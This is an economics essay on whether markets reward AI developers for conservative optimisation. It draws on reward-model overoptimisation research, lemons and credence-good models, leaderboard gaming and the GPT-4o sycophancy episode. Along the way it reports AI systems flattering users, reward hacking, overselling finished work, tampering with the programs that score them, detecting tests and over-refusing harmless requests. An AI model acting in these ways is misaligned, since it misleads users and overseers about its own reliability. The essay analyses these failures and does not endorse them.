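# When markets reward AI developers for conservative optimisation and when they punish it

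## What conservative optimisation means for an AI developer

Conservative optimisation is the practice of training or releasing an AI model short of the highest score it could reach on a measured target, to preserve a safety property that further optimisation would weaken. The target is usually a proxy, a measurable substitute for what the developer or user wants, such as thumbs-up ratings for satisfaction or benchmark scores for competence. The developer, meaning the company that trains the model, has a commercial reason to raise the proxy because it can compare ratings and scores between versions and show them to customers, but it may also have a commercial reason to stop. Which reason is stronger is an economic question, but the answer depends on what the developer gives up by stopping, which depends on how a chatbot acquires its behaviour.

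### Fine-tuning with several reward signals

A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. At that stage it can continue a passage, but it does not reliably answer questions or decline dangerous ones. Developers turn it into a chatbot by fine-tuning it, which means training it further to shape how it behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company behind ChatGPT does this. Engineers first train the model on good answers from people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals rate each answer, and training makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like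 them. Each signal has a weight, and OpenAI says the choice of signals and weights shapes the model's behaviour.

Nobody can rate millions of answers by hand, so many of the signals come from models. A reward model learns from a sample of human judgements to predict how a person would rate an answer, and then rates the rest. For open-ended tasks, developers also use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an AI grader checks an answer against. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) calculates the score by adding up the weights of the criteria that an answer meets, with negative weights for faults, and dividing by the total of the positive weights. If a rubric has two virtues worth 5 and 3 and a fault worth −4, an answer with the first virtue and the fault scores (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125.

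Companies rarely publish the weights they use. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives them for one experiment on Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. All three versions of the model had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, but the weight on a third signal, the predicted chance that a user would attach a heart emoji to the answer, was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7% at the middle weight and by 28% at the highest, compared with the version that ignored hearts. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%.

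The model earned its extra hearts by saying goodbye more often. Users tend to leave a heart when a conversation ends well, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the highest weight put "bye" into 2.8% of its responses, against 0.72% in the baseline, and in some conversations it said goodbye at every turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Meta's researchers saw repetitive farewells only at the highest weight and judged that the middle weight struck the better balance. That choice looks only partly like conservative optimisation, because safety scores fell by a similar amount in both versions, so the middle weight preserved helpfulness more than safety.

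### Why a proxy stops tracking the goal

Goodhart's law holds that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a chatbot that gives one of three answers to a prompt, the first two with a probability of 49% each and the third with 2%. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's score is 60% true acceptability and 40% an irrelevant feature, which the third answer has in such abundance that it scores highest. The reward model looks sound on ordinary output because it ranks the first answer above the second and the third rarely appears. But training that shifts probability towards the highest-scoring answer will shift it towards the worst one.

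Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, separate two effects. The first is noise. If the proxy equals the true value plus independent random error, then choosing answers with high proxy scores partly selects for positive errors, and only a fraction of the apparent gain is real. That fraction is the variance of the true value divided by the combined variance of the value and the error, so half the gain is real when the two variances are equal. This kind of noise never makes the model worse. The second effect is an actual decline, most likely because the answers fall outside the range on which the reward model was trained. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model will keep scoring longer answers higher after extra length has stopped helping anyone.

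The amount of damage depends on what the reward model rewards. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) describes the problem using the economics of regulation, treating the reward model as a regulator that rewards signals it cannot verify. In the paper's experiments, chatbots came to invent specifics under one reward model and deflect questions under another. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, persisted but did not grow. The paper conjectures that it would grow under a reward model that rewarded agreement, as some user ratings effectively do.

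### The drift penalty and a worked curve

Developers have a standard tool for limiting the damage. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective, in which training seeks the model that maximises

expected reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities over answers have drifted from those of the model it started as. It is zero when nothing has changed. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for drift. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point but gives up some reward, while a β of zero removes the penalty, so only the reward counts. The best solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e raised to the power of its reward divided by β, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If one answer scores a point higher than another, its odds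 relative to the other are multiplied by about 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 55 when β is 0.25.

*CARE-RFT* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained the same small model on reasoning with and without the penalty. Without it, the model's score on a mathematics test rose from about 0.41 to 0.61; with it, the score reached only 0.51. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability, the unpenalised model fell from 0.48 to 0.35, while the penalised one stayed at 0.48. The unpenalised model's confidence was also a poorer guide to whether it was right, with a calibration error of 0.21 against 0.125. The penalty therefore removed about half of the gain in mathematics but preserved truthfulness. Part of that loss came from applying the penalty too uniformly, because a modified version, gentler on answers that training consistently rewards, achieved most of the mathematics gain and kept most of the truthfulness.

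*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) lists several recent works that obtained better performance without a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty also doesn't always protect against errors in the proxy reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that it suffices when very large errors are vanishingly rare, but that when such errors are common enough, a model can earn enormous reward while being no more useful than the starting model. In the reward models they examined, very large errors appeared to be rare enough for the penalty to work.

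Gao and colleagues traced the whole path from improvement to decline. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so a large reward model stood in for human judgement, and smaller reward models trained on its labels served as proxies. They applied pressure by reinforcement learning and also by best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite; a larger n means more pressure. For best-of-n the true score followed the curve

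true value = d(a − bd),

where d is the square root of the KL drift, and a and b depend on the quality of the proxy. The researchers chose this form from data with n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict results up to 60,000.

This example uses a = 2 and b = 0.25 and approximates the proxy score with the straight line 2d, although the real proxy scores were less regular.

| Drift d | Proxy score | True value |
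|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 12 | 3 |
| 8 | 16 | 0 |

The slope of the true value is 2 − 0.5d, so it peaks at 4 when d = 4 and falls back to 0 at d = 8, while the proxy doubles between those points. (These numbers were chosen to keep the arithmetic simple; the actual best-of-n experiment ended near d = 3.2.) The curve is flat near its peak, so a developer who stops at d = 3 or overshoots to d = 5 still gets 3.75 of the possible 4. On this curve alone, stopping early is no better than stopping late. The reasons for caution are that the proxy, in the middle column, keeps rising while the true value falls, and that "true value" may leave out some harm.

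In the reinforcement-learning runs, penalising drift had much the same effect as stopping training early, because the true score depended only on how far the model had drifted. Gao and colleagues warned that this finding might be sensitive to their settings. A more serious limitation is that their stand-in for human judgement ignores any gap between what raters choose and what people want.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found over-optimisation in methods that train no separate reward model, and the curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning described it well. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) used real human ratings and derived the same two-term shape for gentle optimisation. This result covers only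 small drifts, at most about 0.3 on the table's scale. A bend in the curve in that range means that gains are flattening, which does not necessarily lead to a fall.

The right stopping point also depends on the amount of data behind the proxy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) showed that the attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of human comparisons. Optimising past what the data can support brings no further gain and risks a decline. Because logarithms grow slowly, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range tested in the paper, raises the square root of the logarithm by only about 40%. A company can pay for more comparisons so that it can optimise harder, but each further increase costs more than the last.

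However, there is evidence that rough proxies often work well enough. Plesner and colleagues trained models on medical, legal and financial tasks with graders of very different quality and no effective drift penalty. One cheap grader captured 95% of the available improvement on average, at about 1% of the grading cost of the most expensive judges. Some runs did fail, and the failures were hard to foresee. A weak grader drove the smallest model well below its untrained baseline, and one model that graded itself collapsed even though its grades agreed fairly well with those of the expensive judges. A developer therefore has to check whether pushing harder on an imperfect measure does harm, rather than assume that it will.

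### The definition and its boundaries

Under the definition, a developer optimises conservatively when it could have reached a higher score but chose not to for the sake of a safety property. On the worked curve, a developer that stops before the peak gives up both proxy score and real usefulness, while one that stops beyond the peak gives up only proxy score. Both cases count as conservative optimisation because customers may pay for the proxy.

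A low score does not by itself show that a company exercised restraint. The company may have lacked the chips, data or skill to do better, even if its model is harmless as a result. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the point formally for an AI that pursues a fixed, imperfect goal. Under the paper's conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe and extreme competence is dangerous, but limiting capability by the right amount averts catastrophe and still produces something valuable. Incompetent and deliberately limited systems may both be safe, but only deliberate limitation is a choice that a market could reward. Outsiders can tell the two apart when they have evidence of the version the developer did not choose, as they do with Meta's highest heart weight.

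Over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests, should be treated separately because it makes a model less useful without making it safer. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) finds almost no correlation (−0.032) across 21 models between the rate of refusing harmless requests and the rate of complying with harmful ones. The most restrictive model refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports a similar lack of correlation across 72 models, although within a single family of already safe models, the more cautious versions tended to refuse more harmless instructions. Some of a company's over-refusal may therefore be a by-product of genuine caution, but across the industry over-refusal is a poor sign of caution.

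Some safety work doesn't reduce usefulness, and it also falls outside the definition. *SAVeR²* (2026) offers a test for reasoning models, which compares reasoning performance before and after safety training and counts any drop as a "safety tax". The size of the tax depends heavily on the method. In *Safety Tax* (2025), training one model on a first set of safety examples cut its average reasoning accuracy by 7.09%, while a second set, made up of blunt refusals, cut it by 30.91% and also made the model safer. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together, but not assuming that improving one must reduce the other. When a method is cheap and has no safety tax, a company has little reason to refuse it, so its adoption is almost no evidence of whether markets reward caution.

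Conservative optimisation takes several forms, some more visible to outsiders than others. A developer can put less weight on a proxy, raise the drift penalty or stop training sooner, and a customer will notice at most a difference in tone. It can keep refusals that users dislike. Users encounter these directly, though they may not be able to tell a justified refusal from a needless one. Meta's heart signal penalised even justified refusals, and the researchers relied on the separate safety signal to preserve them. A developer can also remove material from the training data, such as text on how to carry out cyberattacks, and accept lower scores on tests that draw on it. Finally, it can delay training or release, which rivals and investors can see from the dates.

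### The profit accounts

To see whether any of these choices pays, set it against the most profitable alternative. On the credit side are R, the extra revenue from buyers who notice the caution and value it; F, the profit on future trade that the company would otherwise lose along with its customers' trust; and D, the damages it avoids. On the debit side are L, the profit lost because people use the model less or go elsewhere; C, the added cost of testing, filtering and retraining; and T, the profit lost to delay. Caution pays when

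R + F + D > L + C + T.

Each term is an expected amount in today's money, so a claim for $100 million with a 1% chance of success adds $1 million to D before any discount for time. A customer who stays because they trust the company should be counted in R or F, but not both. The terms on the left tend to be late and uncertain, whereas lost usage shows up within weeks. Harm to people who are neither buyers nor sellers, which economists call an externality, counts only if a court or public anger brings it in through D or F, so caution can benefit society and still lose the company money.

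In the worked curve, the most profitable stopping point depends on what buyers pay for. Suppose that a share w of the company's revenue follows the proxy and the rest follows true value. The company then earns most by stopping at d = 4/(1 − w). With w at zero, it stops at 4, where users are best off. At 20%, it stops at 5, and true value falls to 3.75. At 50%, it stops at 8, where users no longer benefit at all. A company need not be reckless to reach that point if half its revenue depends on ratings. Expected damages that rise with drift would lower the most profitable stopping point.

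Proxy gains can also be worth less than they look. In Meta's data, users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But hearts are rare, and the 28% increase took them from 0.1% of messages to 0.128%. Even if the link were causal and held at that scale, which the data do not establish, the odds of keeping a user would rise by only about 0.02%. A cheerier chatbot might retain users in ways the heart rate doesn't measure. Still, on these figures L could be close to zero, and passing up the 28% increase may have sacrificed nothing.

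### Reading a company's decision

Most of the evidence on real companies comes from their own statements and from the press. For each documented decision, it helps to ask what the company gave up, who noticed, and who bore the loss. Meta's test answers the first question unusually well because Meta randomly assigned users to versions and the paper reports the forgone gain. No buyer could have noticed the choice of weight at the time. On who bore the loss, the paper reports hearts and helpfulness scores but no revenue, and it redacts some of the underlying figures. The case shows that a developer can measure the trade-off and may prefer the milder setting. It can illustrate the idea that a market rewards this preference, but it can't establish it.

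The decisions that become public are also a selected sample. OpenAI did not announce its April 2025 update to GPT-4o in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it published its account of the training only after withdrawing the update for flattering users. If the flattery had been a little milder, OpenAI might never have published an account. There is no public record when a developer pushes a proxy slightly too far and no one complains, or when a team quietly lowers a proxy's weight before launch. Journalists tend to cover failures that users noticed, and companies tend to publicise restraint that reflects well on them, so caution probably looks more profitable than it is on average. It is harder still to account for the sales a company would have made from a model it held back, because nobody observes them.

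## Whether buyers can see that a model is safer

Caution brings in extra revenue (the term R in the profit accounts) only if buyers can tell a cautiously optimised model from a carelessly optimised one. If they can't, they will pay the same for both, and the developer that gave up speed or test scores to be careful earns nothing extra.

### The lemons problem

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) analyses markets where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Its example is used cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad one). An owner who has driven a car for a while knows whether it is good. A buyer can't tell, so good and bad cars sell for the same price, which reflects the average car on offer. Owners of the best cars find that price too low and keep them. The average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and more owners drop out.

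In Akerlof's numerical example, quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2. A car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times its quality to a buyer, so every car should be sold. Suppose the price starts at 2. All owners are willing to sell, the average quality is 1, and buyers will pay only 1.5. At 1.5, owners of cars better than 1.5 withdraw, which leaves an average quality of 0.75, worth 1.125 to a buyer. The same thing happens at any price p, because the average car on offer has quality p/2, which a buyer values at 3p/4, always less than p. No cars sell, although each sale would have created an average gain of half a unit.

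AI developers can choose how careful to be, whereas car owners are stuck with the car they have, but the same logic applies. Suppose a cautious model costs $14 a month per user to supply and a careless one costs $8. Users who could tell them apart would pay $20 for the cautious model and $10 for the careless one. If half the models on sale are cautious and nobody knows which, users will pay the average, $15. The cautious developer then makes $1 per user and the careless one $7, so cautious developers have an incentive to become careless. Once fewer than 40% of models are cautious, the price no longer covers the cost of supplying a cautious one. Cautious models then disappear, even though caution adds $10 of value for $6 of cost. As Akerlof put it, the returns to good quality go mainly to the whole group of sellers rather than to the seller who provides it.

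Akerlof also listed institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, licences and brand names. A brand lets customers punish a seller for poor quality by not buying from it again, but this only works if they find out that the quality was poor.

### What users can learn about a model

In 1970 Phillip Nelson divided goods by when the buyer learns their quality. A buyer can judge a search good before paying, as with the colour of a shirt, but learns the quality of an experience good, such as a restaurant meal, by using it. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality the buyer can't judge reliably even after using them. For example, a car owner whose engine runs well after an expensive repair still doesn't know whether the repair was necessary.

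A chatbot has search, experience and credence properties. Speed is a search property, since anyone with a free trial can judge it in a few minutes. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) classes price and interface as search properties.

Users notice at once when a model refuses a harmless request, but most never ask for anything dangerous, so they never see the refusals that prevent harm. They also can't reliably infer how often a model refuses dangerous requests from how often it refuses harmless ones, because the two rates are almost uncorrelated across models.

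Whether buyers can notice factual errors depends on the task. A programmer can run the model's code and see whether it works, so its accuracy is an experience property, at least until the code fails in some unusual case. Someone who asks about a legal deadline or a drug interaction may never learn that the answer was wrong, or may learn it too late. Flattery is a credence property, and experience with the model can even mislead users about it, because they may well mistake the praise for good judgement.

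Rare dangerous behaviour is the clearest credence property. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found that AI agents writing software for people severely oversold their results in 1.8% of sessions. At that rate, a user has a 70% chance of getting through 20 sessions without a case, compared with 83% for a model that oversells half as often. To tell the two models apart with conventional statistical confidence (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), a buyer would need about 2,600 sessions with each. The buyer would also have to recognise every case, which is difficult when the fault is making work look better than it is. Even the researchers could not reliably compare models on this data, because each model had worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

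### A market in which some users understand

Akerlof's buyers know nothing about the individual car, whereas some AI customers know a good deal about the models they buy. Zhang and colleagues modelled competition with this difference in mind. Two firms each choose between a basic AI model and a more reliable one, and then set prices. The reliable model makes fewer errors, which is worth v to each user, but it is slower or less convenient, which lowers its value to each user by ℓ. It also costs c more per user to run and has a fixed cost F. Only a share λ of users understand the evidence of its reliability. The rest place no value on its reliability when they choose, although they benefit from it afterwards.

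Users also have preferences between the firms that have nothing to do with quality, such as a familiar interface, and t measures how strong these are. If one firm offers the reliable model at price p₁ and its rival the basic one at p₂, the reliable firm's share of the market is

1/2 + (λv − ℓ − p₁ + p₂)/2t.

Each firm then picks the price that earns it most, given the other's price. Solving the two choices together gives a price of t + (λv − ℓ + 2c)/3 for the reliable model and t + (c + ℓ − λv)/3 for the basic one. The reliable firm's profit is

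(3t + λv − ℓ − c)²/18t − F.

In the full model, the firm can also pay for certification to raise λ. This example leaves that out and uses t = 1, v = 1, ℓ = 0.1, c = 0.2 and F = 0.02. If both firms stay basic, each charges 1, serves half the market and earns 0.5. The table shows what happens when one firm switches.

| Users who understand | Reliable model's price | Basic model's price | Reliable firm's market share | Reliable firm's profit | Basic firm's profit |
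|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.17 | 1.03 | 48% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 36% | 1.22 | 0.98 | 51% | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 80% | 1.37 | 0.83 | 58% | 0.66 | 0.35 |

Switching is profitable only if at least about 36% of users understand. The slower service and higher running cost account for 30 of those percentage points, and the fixed cost accounts for the other 6. At 20%, switching would lose money even with no fixed cost, so both firms stay basic. Yet if one firm switched, it would lose 0.05, while total welfare, counting the benefit to all its users, would rise by about 0.32. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap.

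At 80%, the reliable firm's profit of 0.66 doesn't last, because the rival can raise its own profit from 0.35 to 0.48 by switching too. Each firm then earns 0.48, slightly less than when both sold basic models, but their users are better off. The rival starts to follow at almost the same threshold, about 36%, so with these numbers the market goes almost directly from two basic models to two reliable ones. A firm that foresaw this might hesitate to switch first.

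The calculation covers a single round of competition and leaves out the loss of future customers after a bad experience. Zhang and colleagues defend this by arguing that a reputation forms slowly when users can't diagnose errors, which is reasonable for credence properties but less so for code that crashes. The calculation also assumes that users who don't understand the evidence give reliability a value of exactly zero, whereas real people guess from the brand, the price or what a company chooses not to publish. It assumes that each firm sells one product, although a real developer could offer a careful version to hospitals and a faster one to everybody else. Finally, v is the same for every user and covers only the user's own losses, so the 0.32 leaves out harm to other people.

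### Rewarding what buyers can measure

Many buyers fall back on a number that someone else has produced, such as a model's place on a leaderboard. This can give developers even less reason to improve the qualities that the number doesn't measure. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the standard explanation in a 1991 paper on how to pay people who have several tasks. If a school pays teachers according to their pupils' test scores, teachers will spend more time on the tests and less on encouraging curiosity, because effort on one task makes effort on the other harder.

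Suppose a developer puts effort a into a public score and effort b into a safety property that buyers don't see. Their combined cost is (a² + b² + ab)/2, where the ab term means that more effort on one makes effort on the other more costly. The developer also values safety work at 1 per unit of effort for its own reasons, such as its staff's convictions. If the market pays 1 per unit of effort on the score, the developer puts 0.67 into each. If the market pays 1.5, effort on the score rises to 1.33 and effort on safety falls to 0.33. If it pays 2, effort on the score rises to 2 and effort on safety falls to zero, even though the developer values safety work as much as before.

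Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who cannot measure something important may do better to weaken the reward for what it can measure, or even to pay a flat wage. An AI market has no such employer, only thousands of customers, journalists and investors who look at the same ranking, and none of them can make it matter less. However, the argument assumes that work on the score competes with work on safety. Where a training method improves both, a stronger reward for the score will bring more of both.

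### The Llama 4 leaderboard entry

The best-known ranking of chatbots comes from LMArena, now called Arena, a website that shows users two anonymous answers to their prompt and asks which is better. It converts the votes into scores similar to chess ratings, where a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. When Meta launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025, a version of the Maverick model ranked second. The version Meta released was in 32nd place on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

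LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the second-placed version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. It dropped to fifth after a statistical correction for length and formatting. LMArena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version for human preference. Meta had partly disclosed this in its launch announcement, also quoted by Willison, which credited the score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version". Meta denied a separate allegation that it had trained the models on test questions.

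The episode shows that Meta valued a high rank enough to enter a special version of its model. It is weaker evidence that the ranking drew effort away from safety, because Meta released a different version from the one tuned for votes, and the evidence concerns style and rank, not safety. The fall of 30 places also exaggerates the gap in quality. The Decoder pointed out that scores often differed only marginally, and that some older models ranked above widely used ones from Anthropic.

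Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined the site more broadly, using data on two million comparisons and 243 models. Several of them worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They counted the private variants tested between January and March 2025 and found 27 from Meta (43 including a separate leaderboard for images) and 10 from Google. Developers could test these variants anonymously and publish only the best result. Like any choice based on a noisy proxy, this partly selects for luck.

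How much this matters is disputed. Singh and colleagues give two figures for their simulation, a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants and one of about 50 points from testing 20, which can't both describe the same set-up. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary choice of variance, and put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A model with an 11-point lead wins less than 52% of the time. Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlapped. They did, but a developer that picks the best of several entries benefits from exactly that kind of error. LMArena's stronger point is that new votes after launch shrink the advantage to zero, though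 by then the early ranking may already have made headlines.

One of the paper's experiments comes closer to the multitask argument. The researchers trained three copies of a small model for the same number of steps, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples drawn from the leaderboard's data. On a test made of prompts from the site, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with a Llama model. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Training on leaderboard data greatly raised the win rate, while MMLU scores fell slightly, and the fall did not grow steadily with the share of leaderboard data. LMArena added that an AI judge, not human voters, had decided the comparisons. The experiment shows how easily a developer can train for a ranking, but it did not measure the effect on safety.

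### What leaderboards have changed

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets out rules that address the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants a listing shortly before public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if they differ. If a developer has tested a model anonymously, Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in after release. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* dates this practice to September 2025. Developers may still test several variants in private and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every result and suggested a limit of three variants at a time.

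Arena has also begun measuring what a vote on a single answer misses. In October 2026 it introduced an Alignment Index, which uses real sessions with AI agents to track how often a model takes unauthorised actions, attributes claims to the wrong source or falsely reports that it has finished a task. In December it published a ranking of agent safety, described in 凤凰网's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026). Arena gave 15 open-weight models 735 dangerous requests drawn from real conversations, and the models complied with 3.6% to 44.2% of attempts. The ranking doesn't yet include closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini.

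Two other comparisons appeared in the same week. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones, so a developer can't improve its score by refusing everything. The security company Gray Swan tested how often agents cheat, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Buyers can understand a difference that large without statistical training.

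If buyers trust such figures, some credence properties become search properties, and the share of users who understand rises. But each new index is also a new proxy that developers will train for. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers have a much clearer method for raising scores than evaluators have for creating meaningful tests. An index of cheating will help buyers as long as the easiest way to score better on it is to cheat less.

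### Visible costs, hidden benefits, and buyers who test

Customers tend to notice the drawbacks of caution before the benefits. They notice a slow answer within seconds and a needless refusal in the first session, and a developer that declines to tune for votes can see its lower rank within days. The benefits are mostly problems that didn't happen, which are easy to overlook, even for specialists. Until September 2026, Arena's score for how well an agent responds to guidance counted only whether the agent fixed its mistakes after the user pointed them out. A model earned no credit for getting things right the first time, and making more mistakes gave it more chances to score well. Arena changed the formula when it noticed that the newest models needed fewer corrections and the score didn't reflect this.

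The imbalance is smaller for a business that runs its own tests. It can give a model tasks whose answers it already knows and so catch errors that an ordinary user would miss. A company with 300 programmers who each run four sessions a day could collect the 2,600 sessions it needs for each of two models in less than a week, though someone would still have to identify the failures. Zhang and colleagues note that businesses often demand audits or certification before they buy. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that companies are no longer satisfied with standard test scores and want to know which model suits their own work. According to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. AI developers buy the service too, so the figure is a poor measure of how much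 testing their customers do.

The 36% threshold in the worked example assumes that every user buys the same amount. For a real developer, the share of spending matters more than the share of users, so large customers count for more. If businesses that test carefully provide 30% of a developer's revenue, and a tenth of the remaining revenue comes from people who understand the evidence, the total is 37%, just above the threshold. A developer that sells mainly to the public through a cheap subscription could fall well short of it with an equally good model.

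Testing by buyers also has limits. Arena warned, in an announcement quoted by IT之家, that fixed tests stop working once a model detects that it is being tested. Businesses also look for the failures that would cost them money. A law firm that checks for invented citations will pay a developer to get rid of them, but it has little reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger write malware.

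## When users prefer the less cautious model

Better tests and indexes help buyers who want a safer model but can't recognise one, but they don't change the choice of buyers who can recognise it and still prefer a less cautious one. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a sister can read the whole answer and may still go back to the chatbot that took their side. In the profit accounts, buyers' ignorance limits R, the extra revenue from caution. A preference for the riskier behaviour raises L, the profit lost when people use the model less or leave, and better information won't necessarily reduce L.

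The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes a study of a chatbot that changed its opinions to match the user's. When the chatbot also complimented users, participants became sceptical. Without the compliments, they noticed the shifting opinions much less, and many found the chatbot more authentic. A developer that responds to complaints by removing only the compliments may therefore please its customers while the chatbot still changes its opinions to match theirs.

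### Pleasing the buyer who might leave

In a 1975 paper, the economist Michael Spence asked what quality a firm with market power will choose. Line up the buyers from the keenest to the least keen, and let P(x, q) be the most that buyer number x would pay for a product of quality q. A firm that sells to x buyers at a single price can charge only P(x, q), because the last buyer in the line would refuse to pay more. If the firm improves quality slightly, it can raise the price by whatever the improvement is worth to that last buyer, and all x buyers pay the increase. So it keeps improving quality until

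x × (value of a little more quality to the last buyer) = cost of a little more quality.

For buyers as a group, the left-hand side should use the average buyer's value. For a given number of buyers, the firm supplies too little quality when the average buyer values it more than the last buyer does, and too much when the average buyer values it less.

Suppose a chatbot has 50 regular users, who rely on it for decisions, and 50 casual users, who mostly enjoy the conversation. The developer can offer a frank version or a flattering one. The monthly price and the developer's costs are the same for both.

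| | Frank version | Flattering version |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to each regular user | $24 | $21 |
| Worth to each casual user | $18 | $20 |
| Most profitable price | $18 | $20 |
| Revenue | $1,800 | $2,000 |
| Total worth to all users | $2,100 | $2,050 |

The developer earns $200 more from the flattering version, although it is worth $50 less to users in total. Regular users pay $2 more for a product they value less, but they stay because it is still worth more to them than it costs. The developer notices only the casual users, who would have left if the chatbot had been frank and cost $20.

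The same reasoning can favour caution. If the undecided buyer is a hospital that fears errors, and the existing customers are hobbyists who don't mind them, the developer will make the model more careful than its average customer wants. A free chatbot has no price to adjust, but it still has marginal users, the people who might or might not open it today. A developer that sets a target for daily users focuses mainly on them.

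### Why exposing a hidden cost may not pay

Even if a flattering model harms its users, a franker rival may have no reason to tell them. Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson explained why in 2006. For example, a printer might cost $100 to make, and the manufacturer might earn $40 over the printer's life from each buyer who uses its ink. Half of the buyers don't think about the ink, and the other half go to $10 worth of trouble to buy it cheaply elsewhere. The manufacturer then earns an average of $20 per buyer from ink, and competition pushes the price of the printer down to $80.

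An honest manufacturer could sell its printer at $100, with ink at cost, and advertise that the competitor's customers really pay $120. But a buyer who learns this from the advertisement can do better by buying the competitor's $80 printer and avoiding its expensive ink, spending $90 in all. The honest manufacturer has then paid to educate its competitor's customers. It would win these buyers only if avoiding the expensive ink cost them more than $20, the amount by which unwary buyers subsidise the competitor's printer.

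With a flattering chatbot, the hidden harm to users is poorer judgement. The developer gains extra use, which subscriptions or advertising can turn into money for a better free product. A user who learns about the flattery can tell the chatbot to be blunt and keep using it, but the analogy works only if that instruction is effective. If it removes the compliments but not the agreement, users can't easily avoid the harm, and a rival can compete by being franker. Flattery also may not earn enough to subsidise a better free product.

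### The GPT-4o update that test users liked

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is the best-documented case of users preferring a less cautious model, and also of users rejecting one. OpenAI published two accounts within about a week of withdrawing the update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), the other main source, draws on New York Times reporters' interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

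OpenAI says that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had said more simply that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

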